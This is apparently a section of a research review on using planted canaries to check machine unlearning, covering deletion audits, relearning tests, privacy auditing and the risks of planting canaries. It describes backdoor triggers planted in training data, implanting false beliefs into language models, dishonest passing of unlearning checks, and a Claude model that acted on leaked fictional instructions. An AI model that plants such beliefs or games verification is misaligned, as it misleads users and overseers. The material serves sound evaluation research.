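Researchers have used planted items to check unlearning since at least 2020, at first to test whether a company had deleted a customer's data. Planted items can show this reliably if the company is honest. Later studies used them to compare unlearning methods, which comes closer to measuring what a model retains. None of these studies estimates how much of a subject a model still knows.

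### Checking that a company deleted someone's data

European and Californian law lets people demand that a company delete their data, but they can't see whether it has retrained its model without that data. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes a check in which interested users mark some of their data before uploading it to the company.

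One of the team's experiments used a model that sorted news articles into four categories. Each participating user replaced four words near the end of half their articles with four random words of their own, and relabelled those articles with a randomly chosen category. Training on these articles turned the words into a backdoor trigger that only that user knew. After requesting deletion, the user sent the model new articles containing the trigger and counted how often it answered with the chosen category.

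The user then has to decide between two hypotheses. If the company deleted the data, the trigger should work only about as often as chance, at a rate q. If the company kept the data, it should work at a higher rate, p. The user sends n queries and accuses the company if more than t of them produce the chosen category. There are two possible errors, whose probabilities are α and β:

- α is the chance of accusing a company that did delete the data.
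- β is the chance of clearing a company that didn't.

The number of hits follows a binomial distribution, so

α = Σ C(n, k)·qᵏ·(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above t

β = Σ C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from 0 to t

In the news experiment, q was 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and p was 95.6%. With 30 queries, a user should get about eight hits if the company deleted the data and about 29 if it didn't. If the user accuses the company at 17 or more hits, the chance of accusing a company that deleted the data (α) is about one in 2,000, and the chance of missing one that didn't (β) is less than one in 100 billion.

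The team also tested four image datasets. With 5% of users taking part, half of each participant's data marked, and 30 queries, both error rates stayed below one in a thousand on all five datasets.

Those figures use average hit rates, and some users' triggers worked less well. In the news experiment, a single user had an 8% chance of getting a β above one in a thousand. Pooling the results of three users cut this to 0.04%. A few users would have wrongly accused the company. The model had never seen their data, but they still got high hit rates, probably because someone else had picked a similar trigger and the same category.

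These error rates are still far lower than those for most canaries in language models. One reason is that a user can test the same trigger 30 times, whereas an invented fact usually gives only one measurement. The models were also small classifiers, and the marked articles made up a substantial share of their training data.

However, the test only shows whether the model trained on particular records, and the user knows exactly which ones. The user can also reasonably assume that the unmarked half of the data was treated the same way as the marked half, because a company would normally delete or keep a person's records together. But a developer trying to make a model unlearn a hazardous subject has no complete list of the relevant documents, so evidence that the model had forgotten the marked ones wouldn't show that it had forgotten the rest. And if a trigger still worked 60% of the time,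 that would measure the strength of one learned association, not how much of the subject the model retained.

The experiments didn't involve an unlearning method either. To represent deletion, Sommer and colleagues used triggers the model had never trained on, so q is the hit rate after perfect deletion. An imperfect method could leave the rate anywhere between q and p. They suggest using their test to compare unlearning methods.

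### Passing the check while keeping the information

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, showed that a dishonest company could pass a trigger test while keeping information from the data it claimed to have deleted. It could also do this under a stricter check, in which it gives an auditor a record of its retraining and the auditor reproduces each step.

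Different records can teach a model much the same thing, so a trigger test can detect whether the model learned from the marked records, but not whether it got the same information elsewhere. This limitation matters most if regulators or outside auditors have to rely on a developer's own canary results.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods of verifying unlearning and divides them into those that examine a model's behavior and those that examine its parameters or training records. Trigger tests belong to the first group. They take little computation, work with any unlearning method, and mostly require only query access to the model. But they offer no formal guarantee, depend on data planted before training, and rarely show whether the model has forgotten a particular record. Methods in the second group can provide proofs, but these usually require full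 access to the model, a lot of computation and restrictive mathematical assumptions.

The survey also warns that a model can pass one check and fail another, so a company could report whichever result looks better. The field has no agreed definition of forgetting that would settle such cases.

Several of the open problems in the survey apply to hazardous knowledge. Deleting a document may achieve little if near-duplicates remain, and the song lyrics that turned up in 147 documents suggest how common near-duplicates could be. Many behavioral checks work best on unusual records, which models tend to memorize. These checks underestimate how often ordinary records survive. Retraining a large language model is so expensive that researchers rarely have a correct result to compare a check against.

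### Putting the hardest cases in the forget set

The next studies test how well unlearning methods work when the developer is honest. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that most evaluations are too easy because the model has to forget a random sample of its training data. Models memorize some examples much more strongly than others, and a random sample contains few of the strongly memorized ones.

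The team therefore added strongly memorized examples to the forget set and called them canaries. These were real training examples, with no marks or invented content. After unlearning, a simulated attacker tried to tell them apart from similar examples the model had never trained on.

The table shows results for small image classifiers. Each figure is the share of forgotten images that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the images that had never been in training. Random guessing would identify 1% of them.

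| Method | What it does | Random images | Strongly memorized images, in a mixed set | Weakly memorized images, in the same set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GA+ | Raises the loss on the forget set, then retrains on the rest | 7% | 22.8% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the rest | 4% | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| Scrub | Pushes the model away from its original answers on the forget set | 3% | 8.5% | 0% |
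| ℓ₁-sparse | Removes the smallest parameters, then retrains on the rest | 1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

Tests on random samples missed most of the failures. With GA+, for example, the attacker identified more than three times as many strongly memorized images as random ones.

The mix of images also mattered. When the forget set contained only strongly memorized images, GA+ did much better, and the attacker identified just 6% of them. The researchers suspect that weakly memorized images dilute the pressure to forget the others because these methods average their updates over batches, but they leave this to future work. NegGrad+ did not show the same pattern. So for at least some methods, whether a model forgets a canary depends partly on what else it is forgetting.

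The team also fine-tuned two small language models on Wikipedia text and had them unlearn short sequences they had memorized. When the unlearning method was based on raising the loss, the attacker identified up to 54% of the targeted seven-token sequences, again with a 1% false alarm rate.

Strongly memorized canaries are useful for testing whether an unlearning method ever fails. They are less suitable for estimating average survival, because they survive unlearning more often than typical examples do. A developer who applied their survival rate to a whole subject would probably overestimate how much knowledge remained.

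The same study shows why a missing canary is weak evidence that unlearning worked as intended. In the first test, the attacker had to tell forgotten images from unseen ones. In the second, the attacker had to tell whether a response came from an unlearned model or from one that had never trained on the image. With ℓ₁-sparse, the attacker was right 54% of the time on the first test, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but 81% of the time on the second. The unlearned model therefore still responded to the forgotten images differently from a model retrained without them.

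Part of the difference may come from general damage. A retrained model correctly classified 96% of the strongly memorized images it was supposed to keep. The four unlearned models averaged 65%, although each still correctly classified at least 94% of all remaining training images. An evaluation based on overall accuracy would have missed most of this loss.

### Forgetting some biographies and keeping others

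Wei and colleagues looked for the same kind of damage in a language model, using the planted texts in *Hubble*. In many unlearning benchmarks, the model is fine-tuned on the unwanted material shortly before the test. In *Hubble*, the planted texts were part of the pretraining data, as hazardous material normally would be.

The team used the model with eight billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, along with invented biographies and book passages that had each appeared 256 times in its training data. Half of these items went into the forget set, and the model was supposed to keep the other half. A third group contained similar items that the model had never seen. Every item in the first two groups had appeared equally often, so repetition could not explain why a model forgot one and kept another.

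The researchers compared the model with its twin, which was trained without the planted items. An ideal unlearning method would bring performance on the forget set down to the twin's level and leave the other two groups unchanged. For book passages, they measured how well the model predicted the text. For biographies, they gave the model the preceding text and checked whether it could pick the correct next detail from a list.

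None of the three unlearning methods reached the target at any of the settings tried, though SatImp, which adjusts all of the model's parameters, came closest. The other two, RMU and the related Representation Rerouting, alter how the model represents the unwanted text internally. All three weakened the model's memory of the forget set, but they also made it worse on the items it was supposed to keep and on the unseen ones.

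Unlearning methods normally use some other text to preserve the model's abilities. The team had used general Wikipedia articles for this. Using the kept items instead didn't solve the problem, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse.

The target was probably a little too strict. A model retrained without the forget set would still have seen the other planted biographies and learned their usual form. The *Hubble* models with planted text predicted unseen biographies better than their twins, so even perfect unlearning might not bring performance down to the twin's level. But the strict target wouldn't explain the damage to the items the model was supposed to keep.

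That damage is a failure if the aim is to delete one person's data without affecting anyone else's, but it could be partly welcome to a developer who wants to remove a whole hazardous subject. The kept biographies resemble the forget set but aren't in it, like hazardous documents that the developer forgot to list. The results suggest that unlearning can also weaken a model's knowledge of such documents.

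These results also suggest a problem for any estimate based on canaries in the forget set. Unlearning acts directly on those canaries but affects documents outside the set only indirectly, so the canaries could survive at a much lower rate than those documents. The *Hubble* test covered only items with 256 copies, and it doesn't show how large this gap would be for hazardous knowledge.

### Judging a model without a retrained one

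Naderloui et al. and the *Hubble* team could compare their unlearned models with models never trained on the forgotten items. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* examines how much a tester can establish without such a model for comparison.

The researchers worked with nine small models from five families, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. In each run, they taught a model eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They also trained a reference model on the same text without the four facts to be forgotten. Five runs per model produced 45 references and 820 unlearned models, which the researchers used to grade tests that don't require a reference.

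The most successful test compares the forgotten facts with 16 similar facts that no model has ever seen. For each fact, the tester calculates

Δ = loss of the unlearned model − loss of the original model

The original model is the version before the facts were taught, and the test uses wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. If unlearning has worked, Δ should be about the same for the forgotten facts as for the unseen ones. If Δ is consistently lower for the forgotten facts, the model still predicts them too well.

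The test can reject a model only if it includes enough unseen facts. With four forgotten and four unseen facts, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so even the most extreme result, in which all four forgotten facts have the lowest values, would occur by chance once in 70 times. The study tested up to 20 unlearned models together, so it required a chance probability of one in 400 to keep false alarms rare. A test with only four unseen facts could therefore never reject any model, however much the model remembered. With 16 unseen facts, the probability of the most extreme result falls to one in 4,845. Unseen facts are easy to add because nobody has to train a model on them.

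In a final check with fresh wordings, the test rejected all 45 models that had learned the facts and undergone no unlearning, and it accepted 44 of the 45 references. It also rejected 498 of the 820 unlearned models. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were close enough to the never-learned state for the researchers to call them equivalent. The test can therefore detect remaining knowledge but can't confirm that it is gone.

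Stricter tests had problems even with a reference available. The researchers first set fixed limits on how much a model could forget of the facts it was meant to keep, and on how closely it had to return to its earlier state after relearning the forgotten ones. Only one of the 45 references met all the limits, so the limits were evidently wrong.

They then set limits relative to each reference, allowing for how much that reference varies when retrained. Thirty-eight of the 820 unlearned models passed, but 29 of these came from the family that varied most between retrainings and therefore had the most lenient limits. When the researchers applied the strictest family's limit to every model, only four passed.

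They also made models that still had all the knowledge but were much less likely to output the answers. In 12 of 45 cases, such a model passed every test based on its responses, including a comparison with the reference. Brief further training should expose it.

A more basic limit is that a model can infer some facts from other things it knows. The researchers showed this with TOFU, a public benchmark of invented authors. A model retrained without some of the authors still had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, because the answers resembled those for the authors it had seen. On unrelated questions that no model had seen, the loss was about 8. Even successful unlearning could not make the forgotten facts look that unfamiliar, and the test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs.

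The researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that this problem has no general solution. A tester without a reference cannot always distinguish a case where the remaining data imply the forgotten fact from one where they don't. The right level of forgetting differs between the two cases, so any fixed rule must be wrong in at least one.

A tester can sometimes tell which situation applies by giving the original model the supporting evidence in a prompt. If the model then predicts the fact easily, it could probably infer the fact. In controlled experiments, an estimate based on this idea had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the reference and the model that had learned the facts.

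Both this estimate and the main test require a copy of the model from before it learned the facts. If a model picked up hazardous knowledge during pretraining, the developer has no such copy, except early saved ones that contain little knowledge of any kind. Much of the hazardous knowledge may also follow from ordinary science that the developer wants to keep. If so, invented facts the model has never seen would be a poor guide to how unfamiliar the hazardous knowledge should look after unlearning.

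## Do canaries behave like the knowledge they stand for?

Canaries did not behave like real knowledge in the clearest published comparison, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). Deeb and Roger applied the same unlearning methods to real facts a model had learned in pretraining and to invented facts they had taught it by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods appeared to erase most of the invented facts, but none erased much of the real knowledge.

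### Recovering some facts by retraining on others

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning had removed facts or only suppressed them. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, applied unlearning to the whole set, retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts, and tested it on the other fifth. If the model starts answering questions about the held-out facts correctly, they must have stayed in its weights after unlearning, because the retraining can't have taught them.

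The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

The main experiments used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, academic subjects from a general exam benchmark, and WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, with overlapping questions removed. The fourth set paired random names with random birth years, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965". The model couldn't have known these pairings, so the researchers fine-tuned it on them. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157.

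The unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on other text) and training on wrong answers. The strength of each was set so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was meant to keep.

On the three pretrained sets, every recovery rate was above 88%. On the birthdays, the rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods.

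The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which is about 80% of the original margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Allowing for guesses also makes the birthday result look closer to complete removal. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the retraining, and models that had unlearned them by those two methods scored below 35%.

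If a developer had used the birthdays as canaries for the WMDP questions, gradient difference would have passed, because the canaries disappeared and retraining didn't bring them back. The developer would have concluded that the hazardous knowledge was mostly gone too, even though a few hundred example facts were enough to restore most of it.

The first version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining did recover the unlearned birthdays. A few names in that dataset had accidentally appeared more than once, with different birth years. After a peer reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique names, and the result reversed for two of the methods. The results for pretrained knowledge didn't change. It isn't clear why a few duplicates mattered so much, but a small flaw in a set of canaries can evidently change the conclusion.

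Deeb and Roger checked whether the test could recover invented facts that were still in a model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate, then applied unlearning to only the second half, so the facts had to still be there. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others. Since the test can recover invented facts when they are present, real removal is the more likely explanation in the main experiment. The researchers acknowledge that the test could still miss facts hidden one by one in separate places in a model.

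### Invented, or learned late?

Unlike the other facts, the birthdays were invented, and the model had learned them by fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning. Deeb and Roger suspect the fine-tuning caused the different result, because it may make only superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, canaries planted throughout pretraining might behave much more like real knowledge, but planting them earlier wouldn't help if the cause is that the facts were invented.

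Canaries may also behave differently from real knowledge because they are invented. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, explains that the TOFU benchmark uses invented authors because facts about them are easy to control and have little entanglement with real data. That isolation may also be why an unlearning method can remove these facts so cleanly.

Two later studies found a similar contrast in models that handle both images and text. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) made one such model forget 50 fictional people it had learned about through fine-tuning and, separately, 20 celebrities it already knew. Accuracy on the targets fell in both cases. Forgetting the fictional people lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by at most about 10%, while forgetting the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

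Part of that gap may come from the set-up. The team lists LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters, only for the experiments with fictional people. The other experiments may have updated more of the model, which could do more damage regardless of what knowledge is being removed.

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) matched real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones. They fine-tuned two models on the invented items, then applied unlearning with identical settings. Accuracy on the invented items dropped sharply during the first pass through the forget set, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly.

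They also argue mathematically that a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without losing other knowledge by going back to the copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, they prove that under certain assumptions, enough forgetting always removes some other knowledge too, and that the minimum amount lost grows roughly with the square of the forgetting required. The first half of this argument wouldn't apply to canaries planted in pretraining, since no useful earlier copy exists. Whether the second half would apply depends on how entangled the canaries are with the model's other knowledge.

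Neither study separates the effect of a fact being invented from the effect of it being learned late. *Hubble* comes closest to separating them, because its invented biographies were part of the pretraining data. None of the three unlearning methods it tested removed the biographies cleanly, which suggests that timing matters a good deal. But each biography appeared 256 times, and the experiment had no matching set of real facts. Searches up to early December 2026 found no repeat of the birthday contrast in a text-only model.

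Researchers have examined the pretrained half of the contrast more closely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's retraining test, event dates and WMDP questions to compare newer unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that on three models, relearning attacks tended to undo the most unlearning for the methods that had looked best beforehand, with some exceptions.

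*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) disputes what the high recovery rates mean, attributing them to the 5% loss of performance that Deeb and Roger allowed. In its experiments, forgetting achieved before the model's general performance began to suffer survived a fine-tuning attack, but the attack could reverse any forgetting that took place after that point. Robustness could collapse after a disruption of as little as 0.1%.

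This may help to explain the contrast, but it doesn't remove it, because Deeb and Roger allowed the same 5% for the birthdays. If a method can erase isolated facts before it damages anything else, as the result from Kawakami and colleagues suggests, that erasure should last. A canary would then disappear in the early, harmless phase of unlearning, while the knowledge it stands for would survive that phase.

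Relearning tests have critics too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that fine-tuning can introduce knowledge the model never had, and that results depend on the format of the data. Deeb and Roger largely avoid the first problem by using independent facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even when fine-tuned on separate, harmless data, and attributes this to syntax. If so, the birthdays should have been easy to recover, since they all followed much the same few sentence patterns, which makes it more striking that they were not recovered.

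### Random strings and ordinary sentences

Random strings can be harder to erase than real knowledge, although the birthdays were easier. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 220 million parameters to translate between English and German. They added random strings of ten letters and digits to the training data. These strings are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything else the model saw. They also added ordinary sentence pairs, which are in distribution. Each group had 512 items, and different groups appeared once, ten times or 100 times.

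The team then raised the model's loss on one group at a time and tracked how much of the group it still remembered. Their score starts by comparing the loss L on an item x with the loss on reference strings r that the model never saw:

g(x) = average over r of L(x)/(L(x) + L(r))

This is about one-half when the item is as surprising as the references, and it approaches zero as the model memorizes the item. The score, which they call generalized exposure, compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the item:

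generalized exposure = log₂ g(x) for the model that never saw x − log₂ g(x) for the unlearned model

A score of zero means the two models assign the item the same probability relative to the references. A positive score means some memory remains, and a negative score means unlearning has gone too far.

After one pass of unlearning, the average for the random strings was still above 1. The average for the ordinary sentences had already fallen to its minimum, but the model's translations had become much worse. Unlearning the random strings took more steps and harmed the translations less.

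This is probably because ordinary sentences resemble other sentences. When the team unlearned sentences that had appeared 100 times, the model also partly forgot similar sentences that had appeared once. Similar sentences that were never in the training data were hardly affected. Random strings have little in common with one another or with any other text, so the method had to remove each one separately.

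A developer who used these strings as canaries would see them survive after the model had forgotten the ordinary text, and would overestimate how much knowledge was left. With the birthdays, the developer would underestimate it. The experiments differ in model size, unlearning method and test, so they don't contradict each other, but they do show that canaries don't always bias the estimate in the same direction. In both, unlearning removed the invented material with relatively little damage to the rest.

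It is also unclear how far unlearning spreads between similar items. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that unlearning a single example had little effect on similar ones in the language models tested. Baluta and colleagues unlearned 512 sentences at once, which may explain much of the difference in results.

Shared wording can link canaries that are otherwise unrelated. Many canaries use the same template, such as "My ID is:" followed by a random number. Baluta and colleagues warn that a model could learn to recognize the template, so that suppressing one canary suppresses all the others and makes the unlearning method look better than it is. They avoided templates for this reason and didn't measure the effect, but OpenAI found in experiments with codes in emails that canaries in a shared format do affect one another during training.

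Testers usually need dozens of copies of a canary to detect it reliably, while a hazardous detail might appear in the training data only a few times. *Behemoth* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, cites evidence that items seen more often in training are harder to unlearn. The extra copies may therefore make the canary harder to unlearn than the detail it represents.

### Emails with a rare area code

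A canary can match real data in almost every respect and still leave a stronger trace. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this with emails from the energy company Enron in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*. (This is a different team from the one behind *Hubble*.) Like Naderloui and colleagues, the team argues that tests on random samples are too lenient and understate the risk to people whose data is unusual.

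Phone numbers with Houston's 713 area code appear 135,307 times in the collection, while numbers with Allentown's 484 appear once. The team took a random set of emails with phone numbers and made canaries by changing only the area code to the rarest one. They fine-tuned one model on the original emails and another on the altered ones, then made each model forget the emails it was fine-tuned on. The third case used real emails with rare area codes.

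They measured what remained with an attack that tries to tell forgotten emails from unseen ones. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random forgotten email above a random unseen one. The leakage score compares this with a model retrained without the forgotten emails:

leakage = (AUC for the unlearned model − AUC for the retrained model) / AUC for the retrained model

The table gives results for GPT-2, a small older model, when the attack used only the loss. The percentages show leakage after unlearning as a share of leakage before it.

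| | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Real emails, rare area codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 (88%) | 0.251 (89%) | 0.321 (94%) |
| Training on random words | 0.118 (62%) | 0.191 (67%) | 0.210 (62%) |
| Raising the loss | 0.089 (47%) | 0.140 (49%) | 0.127 (37%) |
| Retraining only the last layers | 0.027 (14%) | 0.080 (28%) | 0.124 (36%) |

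Changing three digits raised the leakage by about half. Across three attacks, three datasets and two models, leakage for unusual data was at least 20% higher in most cases. The larger model, Llama-2 7B, showed some exceptions, where some methods overshot and made random emails look less familiar to it than they would to a retrained model.

For plant-capture, the percentage of leakage that survives unlearning matters more than the amount. With the first three methods, the altered emails kept nearly the same share of their original leakage as the random ones. Most of the difference in leakage between the two groups existed before unlearning, because the model had memorized the unusual, altered emails more strongly. This is mildly encouraging for estimating the surviving share. But leakage is only a rough measure of how much a model remembers, and with the last method the altered emails kept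 twice as large a share as the random ones.

Hazardous documents are also rare in ordinary web text. If models retain them as strongly as emails with rare area codes, estimates based on canaries modeled on everyday text would understate how much hazardous knowledge remains.

### Canaries built for the worst case

Privacy auditors have studied canary design more than anyone, and many want canaries that are deliberately unrepresentative. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that developers plant canaries that models don't easily memorize, find little trace of them, and conclude that their models memorize little, while attackers look for whatever is easiest to extract. The researchers therefore made canaries that are easier to memorize, for example by ending an ordinary passage with a token that is very rare in the training data. On a small model,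 a simple test with a 1% false positive rate detected 49.6% of the best canaries, compared with 4.2% for the previous design.

Many canary audits check differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε (apart from a small allowance for failure). If a test flags 1% of unplanted canaries, it can flag at most e^ε times 1% of the planted ones. Leaving aside the allowance and sampling error, a detection rate of 49.6% would mean that ε is at least 3.9, while a rate of 4.2% would show only that it is at least 1.4. The guarantee covers every record, so it makes sense for these audits to use the records that leak most, which give the most informative bound.

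Plant-capture instead needs an average detection rate. Suppose the same test detected 100 hazardous documents in a model's training data. Ignoring false positives, dividing by 49.6% gives an estimate of about 200 documents, and dividing by 4.2% gives about 2,400. Only the design of the canaries differs between the two calculations. A canary that works well for a privacy bound can therefore give a badly wrong count.

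Other auditors want canaries that look more like real data. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Google researchers Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write emails in the general style of the Enron collection. They raised the model's temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, so the emails were odd but mostly readable. Their main reasons for staying close to real data are that LoRA may not have the capacity to learn text that is too strange, and that people may find an audit more reassuring if it tests data like theirs.

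The second reason is close to a concern for representativeness, but Mitchell and colleagues still wanted outliers that are easy to identify, and they compared temperatures by the strength of the canaries' signal. They also found that how unpredictable a canary should be to be most memorable depends on the model and the test. This level rose with the number of trainable LoRA parameters, and it was lower when the attacker had to reconstruct the text than when they only had to detect it. So even a canary that closely resembles real text in one audit may stand out more, or less, in another.

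A canary can look realistic and still be unrepresentative, as happened with artificial bugs in software. Audits don't normally test whether canaries are representative, because a lower bound doesn't require it.

### Facts a model repeats and facts it uses

A model might learn to recite an invented fact without connecting it to anything else it knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how far implanted facts behave like facts learned in pretraining. They examined whether the model applies an implanted fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements.

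The researchers taught false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one fact at a time. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news events to obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, a language model wrote about 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

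Training on documents implanted plausible false facts well. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher figure when it wrote oven software, and the false temperature affected its estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. Most implanted facts also survived when the model argued with another model or was warned that it had just learned something false. Stating the fact in a prompt or editing the model's parameters directly worked much less well than training on documents. The variety of the documents was an important reason, because models trained on paraphrases of a single description applied the facts less widely.

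Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Its internal representations of such facts also differed from those of genuine knowledge. These results count against using canaries like the claim in *ContextLeak* that the sun rises in the west.

The study is the best evidence that planted facts can resemble real knowledge in how a model uses them, but it doesn't show that they would survive unlearning at the same rate. The facts came from fine-tuning, like the birthdays, and the birthdays could probably have passed a simple recall test too. The method would also require a lot of data for plant-capture, since 100 canaries at 40,000 documents each would need four million.

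### Ability assembled from harmless parts

Some hazardous knowledge may not come as facts or documents that someone could list and imitate, although everything so far assumes that it does. A model could learn to carry out cyberattacks from computer science textbooks, or learn weapons-relevant biology from ordinary research, without reading any document that a careful reviewer would reject. A developer could delete dangerous documents before training, but it is much harder to remove an ability when each of its sources is harmless.

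No single planted fact represents such an ability. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test has a similar limit. It needs facts that don't help anyone guess the others, and a skill such as coding can't easily be divided into facts like that. To make a suitable version of WMDP, they removed questions that tested skills and any that seemed to overlap, which left 785 of 3,260. They filtered aggressively, so most of the questions they removed would have been acceptable. But the test had to leave out the skill questions, which may be closest to a dangerous ability.

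Planting practical test questions instead of facts wouldn't necessarily help, since the *Hubble* models memorized planted questions without gaining much general skill.

Canaries might still be useful for estimating how many of the obscure details that an ability depends on survive. Removing such details could make a dangerous task harder even if the general science remains. But the survival rate of the details isn't a direct measure of whether the ability survives.

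The same canary survival rate can correspond to very different chances that a model can still do a task. Suppose a task requires ten facts, 80% of canaries survive unlearning, and the canaries are perfectly representative, so each fact also has an 80% chance of surviving. If the facts survive independently and the model must retain all ten, it can do the task only 11% of the time. If it can work out any missing fact from general science, it can always do the task.

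## What can go wrong when canaries are inserted?

Most of the risks of planting canaries arise only if the model trains on them. A developer who wants to test a filter can plant marked documents, run the filter, check which ones got through, and delete those before training. But the developer has to leave the canaries in the training data to find out what a model has learned, or what it forgets after unlearning.

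Software engineers had a similar worry about error seeding. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, part of a standard guide to the profession, reports that some engineers urge great care when seeding errors because of "the obvious risk of leaving them there". Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, gives an example in which engineers plant 100 faults and testers find 73 of them, along with 219 real ones. The estimated total is 300 real faults, so 81 of those remain, along with 27 planted ones. If the company released the program then, a quarter of its remaining faults would be planted ones.

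According to McConnell's *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997), teams often forget to remove planted errors, and removing them often introduces new errors. McConnell advises taking them all out before final testing and release. To make removal safe, each planted error should be only one or two added lines that an engineer can simply delete.

A trained model has no lines of text to delete, so the developer would have to remove a canary by retraining the model without it or by applying unlearning, which may be the method the canary was meant to test.

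### Effects on general ability

The planted text in *Hubble* came to 79.9 million tokens, counting every copy, or 0.08% of the smaller training collection and 0.016% of the larger one. Wei and colleagues compared the models with and without planted text on standard tests of general ability and found no loss. They cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues, in which performance could fall significantly when repeated text made up more than 3% of the training data, which is more than 30 times the share in either *Hubble* collection.

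A useful set of canaries would probably make up well under 3% of the data in a large pretraining run. The hundred invented facts would fill 5% of Cui and colleagues' small collection but only 0.005% of *Hubble*'s smaller one. Even with 40,000 documents per fact, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, and 500 tokens per document, 100 facts would take up 2% of a 100-billion-token collection, or about 0.01% of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. Those documents were varied rather than repeated, so the 3% figure may not apply to them. Canaries could take up a much larger share of the data in fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller.

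However, tests of general ability can miss damage to particular items. *Hubble* planted puzzles from WinoGrande, a set of paired sentences that are nearly identical but have different answers. When one puzzle of a pair was in the training data, the models did worse on the other than on puzzles they had never seen, presumably because they had learned the planted answer and gave it where it was wrong. A canary that closely resembles a true fact might damage the model's knowledge of that fact in the same way, and a general test would probably miss it.

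### True facts or invented ones

A true hazardous fact would be the most representative canary, but planting one would put back the kind of material the developer is trying to keep out. Detection requires many copies, which would probably teach the model the fact better than one stray web page would.

Privacy auditors faced a similar problem and solved it by inventing their canaries. Mitchell and colleagues point out that synthetic canaries contain nobody's private data, so developers can read and repeat them freely. Repeating real records would put the people in them at greater risk. Invented canaries work for a privacy audit because it only has to show whether the model reveals text it was trained on. A canary for hazardous knowledge also has to represent a subject. The invented facts that are safest to plant are unconnected to anything real, so they may represent the subject poorly.

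Invented text can also teach a model something false. In the best-documented case, this happened by accident. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which an earlier Claude model received fictional instructions, for example to play down concerns about animal welfare. The transcripts ended up in the pretraining data for Claude Opus 4 without the instructions that explained the fiction. In its report on that model, Anthropic describes how an early version then referred to the fictional instructions in conversations where nobody had given them.

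Anthropic attributes this to the number of transcripts and to their format, which resembled one used later in training. Further training, based on an earlier model's replies to the same prompts, removed most but not all of the behavior. The company considers it very unlikely that the transcripts affected the model's behavior more broadly, but it could no longer rely on safety evaluations related to that experiment. Canaries that resemble questions in a test of hazardous knowledge might make that test unreliable too.

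A set of canaries would usually be smaller than the set of transcripts, but not always by much. A hundred facts with 256 documents each would take 25,600 documents, about a sixth of the number of transcripts.

The risk is probably lowest for facts about things that don't exist, such as Heritage Pie, because they contradict nothing. It is higher for false statements about real things, such as the wrong baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues' model later used in oven software. A false claim about chemistry or medicine could similarly mislead people with legitimate questions.

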